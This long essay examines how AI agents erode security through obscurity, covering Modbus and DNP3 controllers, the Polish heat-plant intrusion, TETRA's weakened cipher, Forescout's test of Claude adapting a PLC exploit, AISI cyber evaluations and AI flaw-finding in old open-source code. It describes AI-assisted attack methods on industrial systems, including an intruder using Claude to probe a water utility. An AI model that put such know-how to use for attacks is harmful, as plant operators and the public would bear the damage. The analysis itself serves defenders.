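In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire compares two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from soldiers. He asks how much publishing a secret would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, shown here with examples.

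| | Publishing helps defenders little | Publishing helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing helps attackers little | Public domain: a manual that has been in print for years | Open source: a cipher that experts can check for mistakes |
| Publishing helps attackers a lot | Military: a map of a minefield | Information sharing: a flaw that thousands of companies need to fix |

Hidden defences work best the first time someone attacks them. A soldier who walks into a hidden minefield can seldom try another path, but a hacker who fails to get through a firewall can try something else a minute later with almost no effort. Hiding a design therefore works best when few people attack it, each makes few attempts, they learn little from failing, and they don't share what they learn. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that this model has no numbers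 and ranks factors such as learning only as high or low.

To see how much these conditions matter, suppose a hidden feature could take 1,000 equally likely forms and each attempt tests one of them. If five attackers make four random guesses each, the chance that any of them finds it is only 2%. If 50 attackers make 40 random guesses each, the chance is 86%. An attacker who remembers failed guesses needs at most 1,000, and ten attackers who share their notes need at most 100 each. Once someone publishes the answer, every other attacker needs only one guess.

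When Swire announced the paper on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to his comparison with physical security. Aitel asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, the way he would know if someone had stolen his chair. This is a good objection, because a defender who doesn't notice attacks can't tell when attackers have learned a secret.

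Industrial equipment used to meet all four conditions fairly well. Few hackers were interested in it, and practising meant buying expensive hardware. A clumsy attempt could stop a machine, which would quickly bring an engineer to investigate. The people who understood the equipment worked in the industry and mostly talked to one another.

AI weakens each condition. More people can study an unfamiliar system when an agent does the reading, and each can afford more attempts when one costs a few dollars. Agents also keep notes on what failed. The fourth condition weakens because attackers no longer need to talk to one another to benefit from what others know. A language model's training data includes manuals, forum posts and code that engineers published for their colleagues, and the model can explain the relevant part to someone who wouldn't have known what to look up. Swire's paper discussed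 how search engines had enlarged the public domain, and language models enlarge it further.

This matters most for designs that were obscure only because few people had read about them. If the maker never published a design, a model can't have been trained on a description of it, and an attacker has to get a copy and figure out how it works.

### Controllers that obey anyone

Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power lines. Programmable logic controllers do much of this work. They are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch machines on and off. Many of them communicate by Modbus, a protocol from 1979, or DNP3, which electricity companies adopted in the 1990s.

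As first designed, a Modbus command contains a device number, an action, a location in the device's memory and, if the command changes something, a new value. It ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message so that the device can detect interference on the line. The command contains no password or proof of who sent it, and the controller carries it out if the checksum is correct. A DNP3 message includes the sender's address, but the original protocol gave the controller no way to check that the address was genuine.

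Accepting commands without a password was reasonable when the cable ran inside a locked building. Anyone who could reach the cable could also have turned the valve by hand, and a password might have kept an operator from closing it in an emergency. Isolation took the place of authentication, the checking of who sent a command. The protocol's unfamiliarity also gave some protection, since an intruder who reached the cable probably wouldn't have known what to send.

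Companies later connected these cables to office networks and the internet so that staff and suppliers could monitor equipment remotely. Both protocols now have versions that authenticate commands, but industrial equipment lasts for decades and many older devices can't run them. Small utilities also have little money for replacements. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that in 2023 American states and water associations persuaded an appeals court to block compulsory cybersecurity audits of water utilities.

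The Modbus protocol was no longer obscure by the time attackers had AI agents. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that between September and November 2025 the network company Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus devices, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Many people could therefore find these devices and read from them, but only one machine tried to change anything.

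Attackers can compromise some devices without knowing their protocols. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes break-ins at American petrol stations whose tank gauges were connected to the internet without a password. The intruders falsified the fuel levels on operators' screens, though officials reported no physical damage.

### A private network that wasn't isolated

A Polish case shows how isolation can fail unnoticed. Grid operators there exchange data with wind farms and power plants over private mobile networks, whose SIM cards can't be reached from the internet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how an intruder broke into a wind farm, crossed one of these networks, and used a device that still had its factory password to enter a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people.

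He then stopped several of the plant's controllers and set passwords on them to slow the repairs. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The grid operator required its equipment and the wind farm's to communicate over a serial cable using DNP3, and the wind farm complied. But the operator had no rule for the mobile router's administration page, which the intruder could reach through another connection. The private network also let any device contact any other. CERT Polska found that this was common in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere.

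The intruder searched the private network and the plant for more than a week before acting. AI agents now do this kind of patient work with little human effort, though CERT Polska doesn't mention AI. The plant's isolation depended on nobody exploring a network that thousands of devices could share.

### Secret radio ciphers

TETRA is a digital radio standard for police, ambulance services, railways and power companies. Its designers kept the encryption algorithms secret from the 1990s on, and manufacturers had to promise not to reveal them. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a radio and in 2023 disclosed five flaws. One cipher was supposed to use 80-bit keys but contained a step that shortened them to 32 bits.

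The flaw in TETRA's encryption reduced the number of keys by a factor of about 281 trillion, to 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Outside cryptographers would probably have noticed it in the 1990s if they had been allowed to see the design. TETRA fit Swire's open-source case, where publication helps defenders more than attackers, but its designers treated it as a military secret. Users didn't learn of the flaw for more than twenty years because of that secrecy, and nobody can rule out that a spy agency found it earlier. ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, later decided to publish the algorithms.

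A more recent incident required less expertise. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that on 5 April 2026 a student halted four of Taiwan's high-speed trains for 48 minutes by imitating one of the railway's TETRA radios and sending an alarm. He bought his equipment online, and an accomplice supplied some of the settings he needed. The railway had reportedly not changed those settings in the system's 19 years of service.

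The settings worked as a key, and Kerckhoffs had asked for keys that users can easily change. If the railway had changed them every month, the student's information would soon have been useless. There is no report that he used AI. Determined amateurs could sometimes defeat obscure systems without it, so future attacks of this kind will not necessarily be evidence of what AI can do.

### Reading closed firmware

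Buyers of closed software receive the compiled code that a processor runs, without the readable source code that programmers wrote. The same is true of closed firmware, the software built into a device. Working out what a program does from its compiled code is called reverse engineering, and it has long been slow, specialised work.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) count reverse engineering as part of the one-off effort that led attackers to prefer popular products. They expect AI agents to reduce this effort, and they warn that intruders could then use neglected embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment, to reach more sensitive networks. The intruder at the Polish plant used its controller this way, but needed only a factory password.

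The security company Forescout tested how far AI can reduce the effort of attacking such devices. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one model of controller made by WAGO, a German manufacturer. They gave Claude that exploit, along with a similar model and its firmware, and asked it to adapt the exploit to the second model. They had no source code and no tool for watching the program run on the device.

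Claude succeeded, and the final stage cost $535.74 in AI use over eight and a half hours. But a researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and explain parts of the code, and the team had to switch to a stronger model partway through. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. When the team asked for something more ambitious built on the exploit, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the device's memory and destroyed the controller.

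Claude also started from a known flaw and a working exploit, so the test is weak evidence of its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar firmware. An early session did turn up a possible second flaw, which the researchers set aside to investigate separately. But once Claude controlled the device, it needed only 12 minutes to go from a harmless trial to two programs that sent network messages the researchers chose. Most of the money went toward understanding this controller model, an expense an attacker would pay only once. Spread over 1,000 exposed controllers with the same firmware, $535.74 is about 54 cents each, not counting the researcher's time.

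The help Claude needed is a poor guide to what later models will need. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government on a set of hacking tasks that includes reverse engineering. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the first half of 2026, succeeded every time on all six tasks estimated to take an expert more than eight hours.

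Those results don't transfer directly to controllers. AISI's tasks are self-contained, mix several skills and can be restarted after a mistake, while Forescout's controller couldn't be repaired. An attacker can practise on spare controllers, but not on a copy of the victim's whole plant.

### AI-assisted attacks on industrial systems

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on operational technology took place in Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility, one of several Mexican public bodies he had attacked. He was stealing data and had no plan to touch industrial equipment. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, is based on more than 350 files from the attacks, most of them scripts that AI had written.

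While exploring the network, Claude came across a server that passed data between the office and the water system's equipment. It recognised what the server was for, judged it a valuable target and looked up the maker's documentation. It then tried many likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment behind the server.

Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems easier for an intruder to notice. That seems right on this evidence. Many intruders on office networks must have passed such servers without recognizing them. This accidental protection is disappearing, though a decent password still stopped this attack.

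*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes a more deliberate effort, in which attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers in American factories, power companies and waterworks. They looked for internet-exposed controllers with weak or factory-set authentication. The US agencies report no damage but believe the attackers were exploring targets and preparing for later disruption.

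Siemens never fully published the protocol these controllers use, but programmers reverse engineered it long ago and shared free code for it. The attackers' AI built its scripts on that code, so it didn't have to work out the protocol itself. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They give no measurements, but the claim is believable because so much of the material was public.

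In tests, models have gotten further than the Monterrey attacker did, but against easier targets. One test uses Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated network, for what Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model couldn't complete the attack. It got stuck in the ordinary office-type parts of the network, so the failure doesn't show that it couldn't handle industrial equipment. A few weeks later, a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

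Other attackers may soon have similar ability. AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested by June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds, models that anyone can download will be able to complete Cooling Tower by about the end of 2026.

### Knowing the protocol and knowing the plant

An attacker who can send commands to a controller still has to know which ones will do what he wants. One memory location may hold a pump's speed and the next a clock setting, and every plant arranges them differently. Help Net Security argues that attacks with physical effects have stayed rare because attackers lack this knowledge of the process, not knowledge of the protocol. It quotes Kaspersky's researchers, who call many modern attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

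An intruder at an Israeli food producer changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware meant for Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a mistake in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target. Even without that mistake, the part meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure would only have added text to a file.

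Help Net Security attributes the difference between these outcomes entirely to domain knowledge. That explanation is convincing for the food producer, but ZionSiphon failed largely because of bad programming. Its developers knew what they wanted the water plant to do. A model that writes and tests code could have found the faulty check quickly and might well have completed some of the missing parts. AI therefore removes one common reason for failure, even without knowledge of a particular plant.

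An attacker needs both general engineering knowledge and knowledge of the specific plant, and AI has made the general knowledge much less scarce. Textbooks explain, for example, that liquid can wreck a gas compressor, and a language model can explain it too. It is harder to learn which controller runs which machine in a particular plant, what limits the engineers set and which safety devices would activate. No model can have learned these details in training unless someone published them.

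Much of it is written down, however. Engineers store a controller's program and the names of its inputs and outputs in project files. Help Net Security reports that a group the US government believes is linked to Iran has taken such files from American controllers since March 2026. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that engineering firms and suppliers often hold detailed documentation for many plants at once, and that attackers increasingly target them. A thief used to need an engineer to make sense of such files. An AI model that can search a thousand stolen emails for blackmail material can presumably read wiring lists, though probably with more mistakes.

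In 2020, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's CSET, predicted that machine learning would mainly help attackers who were already skilled. Modelling an industrial process would save advanced attackers some failures but would not help less sophisticated ones. Language models have already helped one newcomer, the Monterrey attacker, who learned from Claude that he had found an industrial system. He never got far enough to need a model of the process, so the prediction may still hold for attacks that cause precise physical damage.

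Testing remains the hardest part to replace. The makers of Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, reportedly tried it on real centrifuges first. An attacker who can't do that has to experiment on the victim's plant, where a mistake may reveal him or, as happened to Forescout, break the device he depends on. In Swire's terms, the attacker gets few attempts and learns little from each, because what he learns at one plant may be wrong at the next.

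This protection could weaken if plant staff mistake an attacker's experiments for faults. The Polish plant's managers didn't recognise the attack at first and blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. Simulations could also weaken it by replacing some of the testing. Anthropic describes a project in which PNNL, a US government laboratory, had Claude reproduce attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. But Claude worked with tools and a model plant that researchers had built for it, and most attackers would have to build their own.

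Precise sabotage is still beyond most attackers, though more can manage it than in 2024. Obscurity offers the most protection to a plant with unusual equipment whose drawings no outsider holds, and the least where many sites use the same package, as some tank gauges, wind farms and small waterworks do, because what an attacker learns at one site works at the others. The intruder at the Polish plant disabled network devices in the same way as at the renewable energy sites attacked that day, and CERT Polska is confident that the intruder had automated this step.

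### Why random damage takes less knowledge

Someone who wants any damage at all has a much easier job. Suppose a plant has 1,000 settings and a change to any one of 20 would stop production, while destroying a certain machine requires changing two particular ones. An attacker who changes 50 settings at random has about a 64% chance of stopping production. His chance of hitting both of the particular settings is about one in 400, and he would also have to give them the right values. (These numbers are invented, and real plants have alarms and limits that make both less likely.)

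The Polish intruder didn't need to understand the turbine to stop it. He switched off the controllers, and the plant was designed so that the turbine then stopped. He also tried to reach some motor drives and failed, probably because he hadn't found out how they were set up, but this made little difference to the outage. Any competent ransomware gang can disable the ordinary servers that operators use to see and manage an industrial process, and SANS describes long stoppages in which attackers did that and touched no controllers.

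Random changes usually cause an outage, but they can also do physical damage. Kaspersky ICS CERT says that an attack in Køge, Denmark, burst a main pipeline, and that intruders broke into water plants in five Polish towns and in some cases could change how equipment ran. A vandal or a hostile state may be satisfied with whatever happens. So may a criminal, since the owner of a stopped factory will consider paying no matter which machine the attacker hit.

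The best protection against both kinds of attack is equipment that can't be controlled over the network. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, whatever commands a controller sends to the pumps, and even an attacker who fully understands the valve can't disable it remotely. In 2025 hackers tried to disrupt a Swedish heating plant, and the government said the plant's built-in protection stopped them. Formal security levels for industrial systems, by contrast, grade defences partly by how skilled the attacker is assumed to be.

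Staff who can run a plant by hand also limit the damage. When ransomware hit the control server of the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, operators worked manually for about 16 hours and the water stayed safe. Manual operation requires people on site, though. The attacks in Poland hit about 30 renewable energy facilities in a single day, and many such facilities have no permanent staff.

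## Leaving old code unaudited

Anyone can download open-source software and read its code, so studying it takes no reverse engineering. Much of it is old, including parts of operating systems, browsers and video players that programmers wrote in the 1990s and have hardly changed since. Code that is still in use although few people understand or review it is called legacy code. Companies that build products on it seldom pay anyone to audit it, that is, to read it systematically for flaws. They have mostly assumed that code that has run on millions of computers for twenty years must be sound.

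### Two reasons to trust old code

One reason for this trust is that many people have supposedly read the code. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough users and programmers, someone will notice any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. This "many eyes" argument works well for bugs that people run into, but it is weaker for security because hardly anyone who uses a program looks at its code. A large share of the world's websites relied on the encryption library OpenSSL, which had one full-time developer. For two years, until April 2014, it contained a flaw called Heartbleed, which let outsiders read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers.

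Decades of use test a program only on the inputs that ordinary people give it, and an attacker can choose an input that nobody would produce by accident.

The other reason is that any flaw still left must be very hard to find. In a post to a security mailing list, *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) argued that a long record of flaws doesn't make a product less secure than others today. He preferred to judge a product by how thoroughly people had audited it, who those people were, and how complex its latest flaws were. Sendmail, an email server once notorious for its holes, did well on the last measure because its recent flaws were complicated and far from obvious.

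This is a sensible way to judge software, but it measures safety by how much skilled labour an attacker needs to find the next flaw. Code that passes this test is safe only while that labour is expensive.

### Whether flaws run out

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether auditing old code achieves much. If a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers fix 50, an attacker has half as many left to find. If it has 10,000, fixing 50 removes only half a percent of them, too few for an attacker to notice.

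Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for evidence that flaws were running out and found little. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at the same rate for years. If so, the great effort of finding and patching them does little to improve security.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine*, a paper on whether software spoils or improves with age. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security, and traced every known flaw to the version that introduced it. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and covered the next seven and a half years.

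People reported 140 flaws in that time, and 87 of them (62%) were already in version 2.3, mostly because so much of the old code remained. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 1998. Half of the 87 flaws took more than two and a half years to be found. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people were finding them at a rate of about 19 a year (0.051 a day) at the start and about nine a year (0.024 a day) at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original code, which implies that about 42 were left.

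The main weakness in this, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged, is that they had no record of how many people were looking for flaws, how long they looked, or how skilled they were. A falling count could mean that flaws were running out or that the searchers had lost interest. This concern is worth taking seriously because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of flaws fixed in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects rose and fell in proportion to the number of people fixing them.

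Age can also help attackers. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) described a "honeymoon" between a new release and the discovery of its first flaw, and argued that its length depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system. But in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become more secure. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

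All these studies counted flaws that human specialists and their tools had found, so they could not include flaws that such people were unlikely ever to notice.

### What the AI reviewers found

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source code. The affected projects included Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, and OpenSC, which handles smart cards, according to The Hacker News (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had ordinary analysis tools but no special instructions, and that people checked every finding.

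Firefox was a harder test because professionals have searched it for flaws for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws there in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues tested it at Anthropic (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). They ran many copies of the model on each project, pointed each copy at a different file, and had another copy throw out trivial findings. Many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old.

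The oldest bug was in OpenBSD networking code from 1998. It let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. The code contained two small mistakes that were harmless separately but, combined with a quirk in how computers compare very large numbers, made a supposedly impossible condition true. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the repair and confirmed that the lines around it were about 27 years old. OpenBSD's notice called the repair a reliability fix, so its developers may have thought the bug less serious than Anthropic did.

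The flaw was in OpenBSD for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it isn't among their 140 flaws. One of the most carefully audited systems in the world still had a serious mistake in a part that every connection uses. This doesn't prove Ozment and Schechter wrong, since their model left room for dozens of undiscovered flaws. Mythos Preview made several dozen other findings in OpenBSD, but twenty more years of new code could easily explain that number.

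In Linux, the model found several flaws that let a user with no special rights take over the machine. FFmpeg, which most large video services use, had a flaw that began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became dangerous when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. It is still notable because so many people and programs had missed it, even though researchers have written whole papers on testing software like FFmpeg.

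In another test, though, the researchers ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and it took complete control of the program in only ten cases. Opus 4.6 had not done so in any, so the improvement was large, but the low success rate is also some evidence that years of testing had made these projects more secure.

### Attention as the scarce resource

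Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, offers an explanation for these discoveries in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). He argues that software was protected partly by sound engineering and partly by "a scarcity of elite attention". The best researchers spent months learning how a browser lays out fonts in memory, because this helped them break into browsers, which brought money and prestige. Nobody wanted to learn how a hospital printer worked. Criminals could have made money from a flaw in one, but specialists could make more elsewhere.

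Ptacek thinks that language models are unusually well suited to most of the work of finding vulnerabilities. A flaw is usually a new instance of a known kind of mistake, and models are trained on descriptions of all the published kinds. The researcher then has to solve the long, tedious puzzle of whether an outsider can reach the mistake, and test whether it can be exploited. Ptacek did this work professionally for fifteen years and found that his most important discoveries tended to be the boring ones.

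Testers had relied on fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. The FFmpeg flaw appears only when a single video frame has more than 65,000 slices. Real videos use a handful, so random changes to them would practically never produce such a frame. However, a reader who understands the code can notice that one part allows any number of slices while another has room for only a limited number.

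Patience matters as much as understanding. Suppose a reviewer has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing a subtle flaw on each pass through the code. After 1,000 independent passes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000, or less than $20 each. If a specialist who costs $1,000 a day spent only one day on each pass, the same number would cost $1 million, and nobody would stay alert for the 600th. (The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.)

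Some of the researchers Ptacek consulted had reservations. One expected layered protections to keep flaws hard to exploit even when they are easy to find. Another, whom he calls the smartest he knows, pointed out that models learn from published techniques, and that the best specialists have many they never wrote down. If that is right, the most original human work will keep its value. Old code is still exposed, because attackers can break into most of it using a variation on a well-known mistake.

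### A stock of flaws

Finding a flaw doesn't remove it. To see how much this matters, divide the flaws in a body of code into those that are still hidden and a backlog that people have found but not yet fixed. Each month,

hidden flaws change by: newly written − found

the backlog changes by: found − fixed

so the total changes by: newly written − fixed.

The number of flaws found cancels out of the last line, so however good the reviewers are, code gets safer only if people fix flaws faster than programmers write new ones.

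Take a body of old code with 10,000 hidden flaws, to which programmers add 50 a month. Before AI, reviewers found 0.5% of the hidden flaws each month, which is also 50, and maintainers fixed them all. The total could stay at 10,000 for decades, and the code would look healthy because nobody had an unfixed flaw on file. Then AI lets reviewers find 10% of the hidden flaws each month, while maintainers, working flat out, can fix 200. (All these numbers are invented.)

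| Month | Found that month | Fixed that month | Still hidden | Backlog | Total present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 9,050 | 800 | 9,850 |
| 6 | 611 | 200 | 5,549 | 3,551 | 9,100 |
| 12 | 348 | 200 | 3,183 | 5,017 | 8,200 |
| 24 | 134 | 200 | 1,258 | 5,142 | 6,400 |
| 36 | 74 | 200 | 714 | 3,886 | 4,600 |
| 60 | 52 | 200 | 517 | 483 | 1,000 |

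New discoveries fall by almost two thirds within a year, but the emergency is not ending, because 82% of the original number of flaws are still in the code. The backlog keeps growing until month 18 and takes more than five years to clear.

An attacker searching the same code with a similar model can use any unfixed flaw, whether or not the defenders have recorded it, so his chances depend on the total number left in the code. Doubling fixes to 400 a month would clear the backlog in just over two years, whereas better reviewers would only make it grow faster.

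The backlog also depends on how fast programmers add new flaws. If they used AI to write five times as much code with as many flaws per line, they would add 250 flaws a month instead of 50, and maintainers who fixed 200 a month would fall further behind every month.

Rescorla's pessimistic case corresponds to a much larger stock of hidden flaws. If there were a million and reviewers found the same 1,000 in the first month, they would still be finding about 989 a month a year later, a decline too small to distinguish from a constant rate in any study.

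### Levelling off, and the queue for repairs

Cisco Talos expects the surge in published flaws to end. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, explains that most of the flaws come from a limited amount of old code in big, widely used products. The numbers should fall once AI has worked through this backlog and programmers use it to check new code before release. Talos compares the surge with that in format-string flaws, a kind of mistake in how programs print text, which researchers first recognised in 2000. Hinton's summary of the comparison is that discoveries climbed until 2005 and then declined. So far, AI has found more flaws of the old kinds but no new kind. The Register (2006) described earlier research that fitted an S-shaped curve to monthly counts of flaws, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off.

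The argument is plausible, and the table above fits it. But format-string flaws were one narrow kind of mistake that simple tools could detect. The present surge covers every kind of flaw, and the reviewers keep improving. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on the first search would have been badly wrong. A levelling off may mean only that one generation of models has found what it can.

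Talos has better support from curl, a small, heavily audited program that transfers files over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and found that only one was a real flaw, of low severity. In the autumn he received 45 more reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had analysed 34 of them by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Curl may have few serious flaws left, but it would be rash to expect the same of code that has had less care, and APNIC notes that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

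The backlog is easiest to measure in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software, and itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than the number of flaws published worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, so tens of thousands of them can't have had their own public entries by then.

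Outsiders can see little of what the partners do with flaws in their own software. For open-source software, Anthropic keeps a public dashboard and a more detailed ledger. On 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the 7,349 that had entries in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had received reports of 4,866 more. Another 193 were waiting to be reported, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, and VulnCheck called the result a staggering failure.

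That is too harsh. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. He also compares the analysis with the dashboard, which listed 629 findings that maintainers had patched, whether or not they had answered the report. The dashboard figure was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so maintainers had patched about 200 findings in roughly two months, not 15. At least 2,770 of the 4,866 unfixed reports had also entered the ledger since September, and maintainers usually get 90 days.

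Even on the more favourable figures, at about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the vulnerabilities already reported to them. Most findings have not yet been reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) states that outside experts had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years.

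In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), Anthropic said it was short of people to check findings. It now lets projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted every finding. This reduces Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to maintainers.

A report makes less work for maintainers when a machine can confirm it. Automatic tools reliably detect errors in how a program uses memory, and all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox turned out to be real. But a real bug isn't always a security flaw. Someone who knows the project has to decide whether an attacker could reach it and whether the maintainers ever promised that the program would withstand such an input. The dashboard's 94.2% rate of valid findings includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers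 have decided not to fix, which is one reason it looks so much better than Stenberg's experience. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings therefore give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first.

Commercial firms are fixing flaws faster than volunteer projects. Anthropic says that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Several volunteer maintainers had by then asked Anthropic to slow down.

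So far attackers have made little visible use of these discoveries. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. That is reassuring about those flaws, but it doesn't cover the thousands that remain unfixed and unpublished, which attackers could find without Anthropic's list.

### Code that nobody dares to change

Some organizations could fix almost none of the flaws in their software even if they knew about all of them. Banks, insurers and governments use mainframes (large central computers) to run programs written in the 1970s or earlier in languages such as COBOL. Many of the programmers who wrote them have retired or died. When unemployment claims soared in April 2020, New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL because the state's benefits system depended on it.

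Changing an old program is risky because nobody knows everything it does. A line that looks like a mistake may be how a bank has calculated interest on one kind of loan since 1983, and five other programs may depend on that result. Often there are no tests that would reveal the damage before customers noticed it. Leaving the code alone was reasonable as long as few people could understand it well enough to attack it.

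These programs are better protected than open-source software in that outsiders can't download them. An attacker has to break into the network and steal the code, or experiment on the running system. But once he has the code, a language model can explain much of the COBOL to him, so the obscurity of the language no longer adds much to the protection the network provides.

The owner can use the same ability. An AI audit on the scale of the OpenBSD search would cost a bank about $20,000, far less than a single failed upgrade. A model can also describe what each part of the program does and write tests that record its current behaviour, so that programmers can see whether a repair has changed anything else. It can't determine whether an odd result is a mistake or a rule that somebody once agreed on with the tax office. People who know the business have to decide that, which will limit how fast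 the repairs go.

An audit is useful even when the code can't be repaired, as long as the owner acts on it in some other way. If exploiting a flaw requires a 300-digit account number, a newer program in front of the mainframe can reject numbers that long. The owner can also switch off unused functions or let fewer machines connect. If the owner does none of this, the audit only produces a list of flaws that would help an attacker who obtained it.

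Old code inside equipment can be just as hard to replace. Ptacek mentions routers and printers in regional banks and hospitals, where someone has to drive to the building and push a button to install a fix. Suppose a hospital group has 3,000 such devices and one technician can update ten a day. One round would take 300 working days, more than a year, and by then AI reviewers would probably have found more flaws in the devices the technician updated first.

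## Ignoring software with few users or no maintainer

Skilled people were reading the code of OpenBSD, Firefox and curl long before AI arrived, but most programs have never had a reviewer. Long-tail software means the many programs that each have few users, such as an add-on that puts a booking calendar on a guesthouse's website. Its developer may be one person working at weekends, or someone who lost interest years ago. The guesthouse has usually been safe anyway because attackers hadn't read the add-on's code either.

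### Why attackers and honest researchers looked elsewhere

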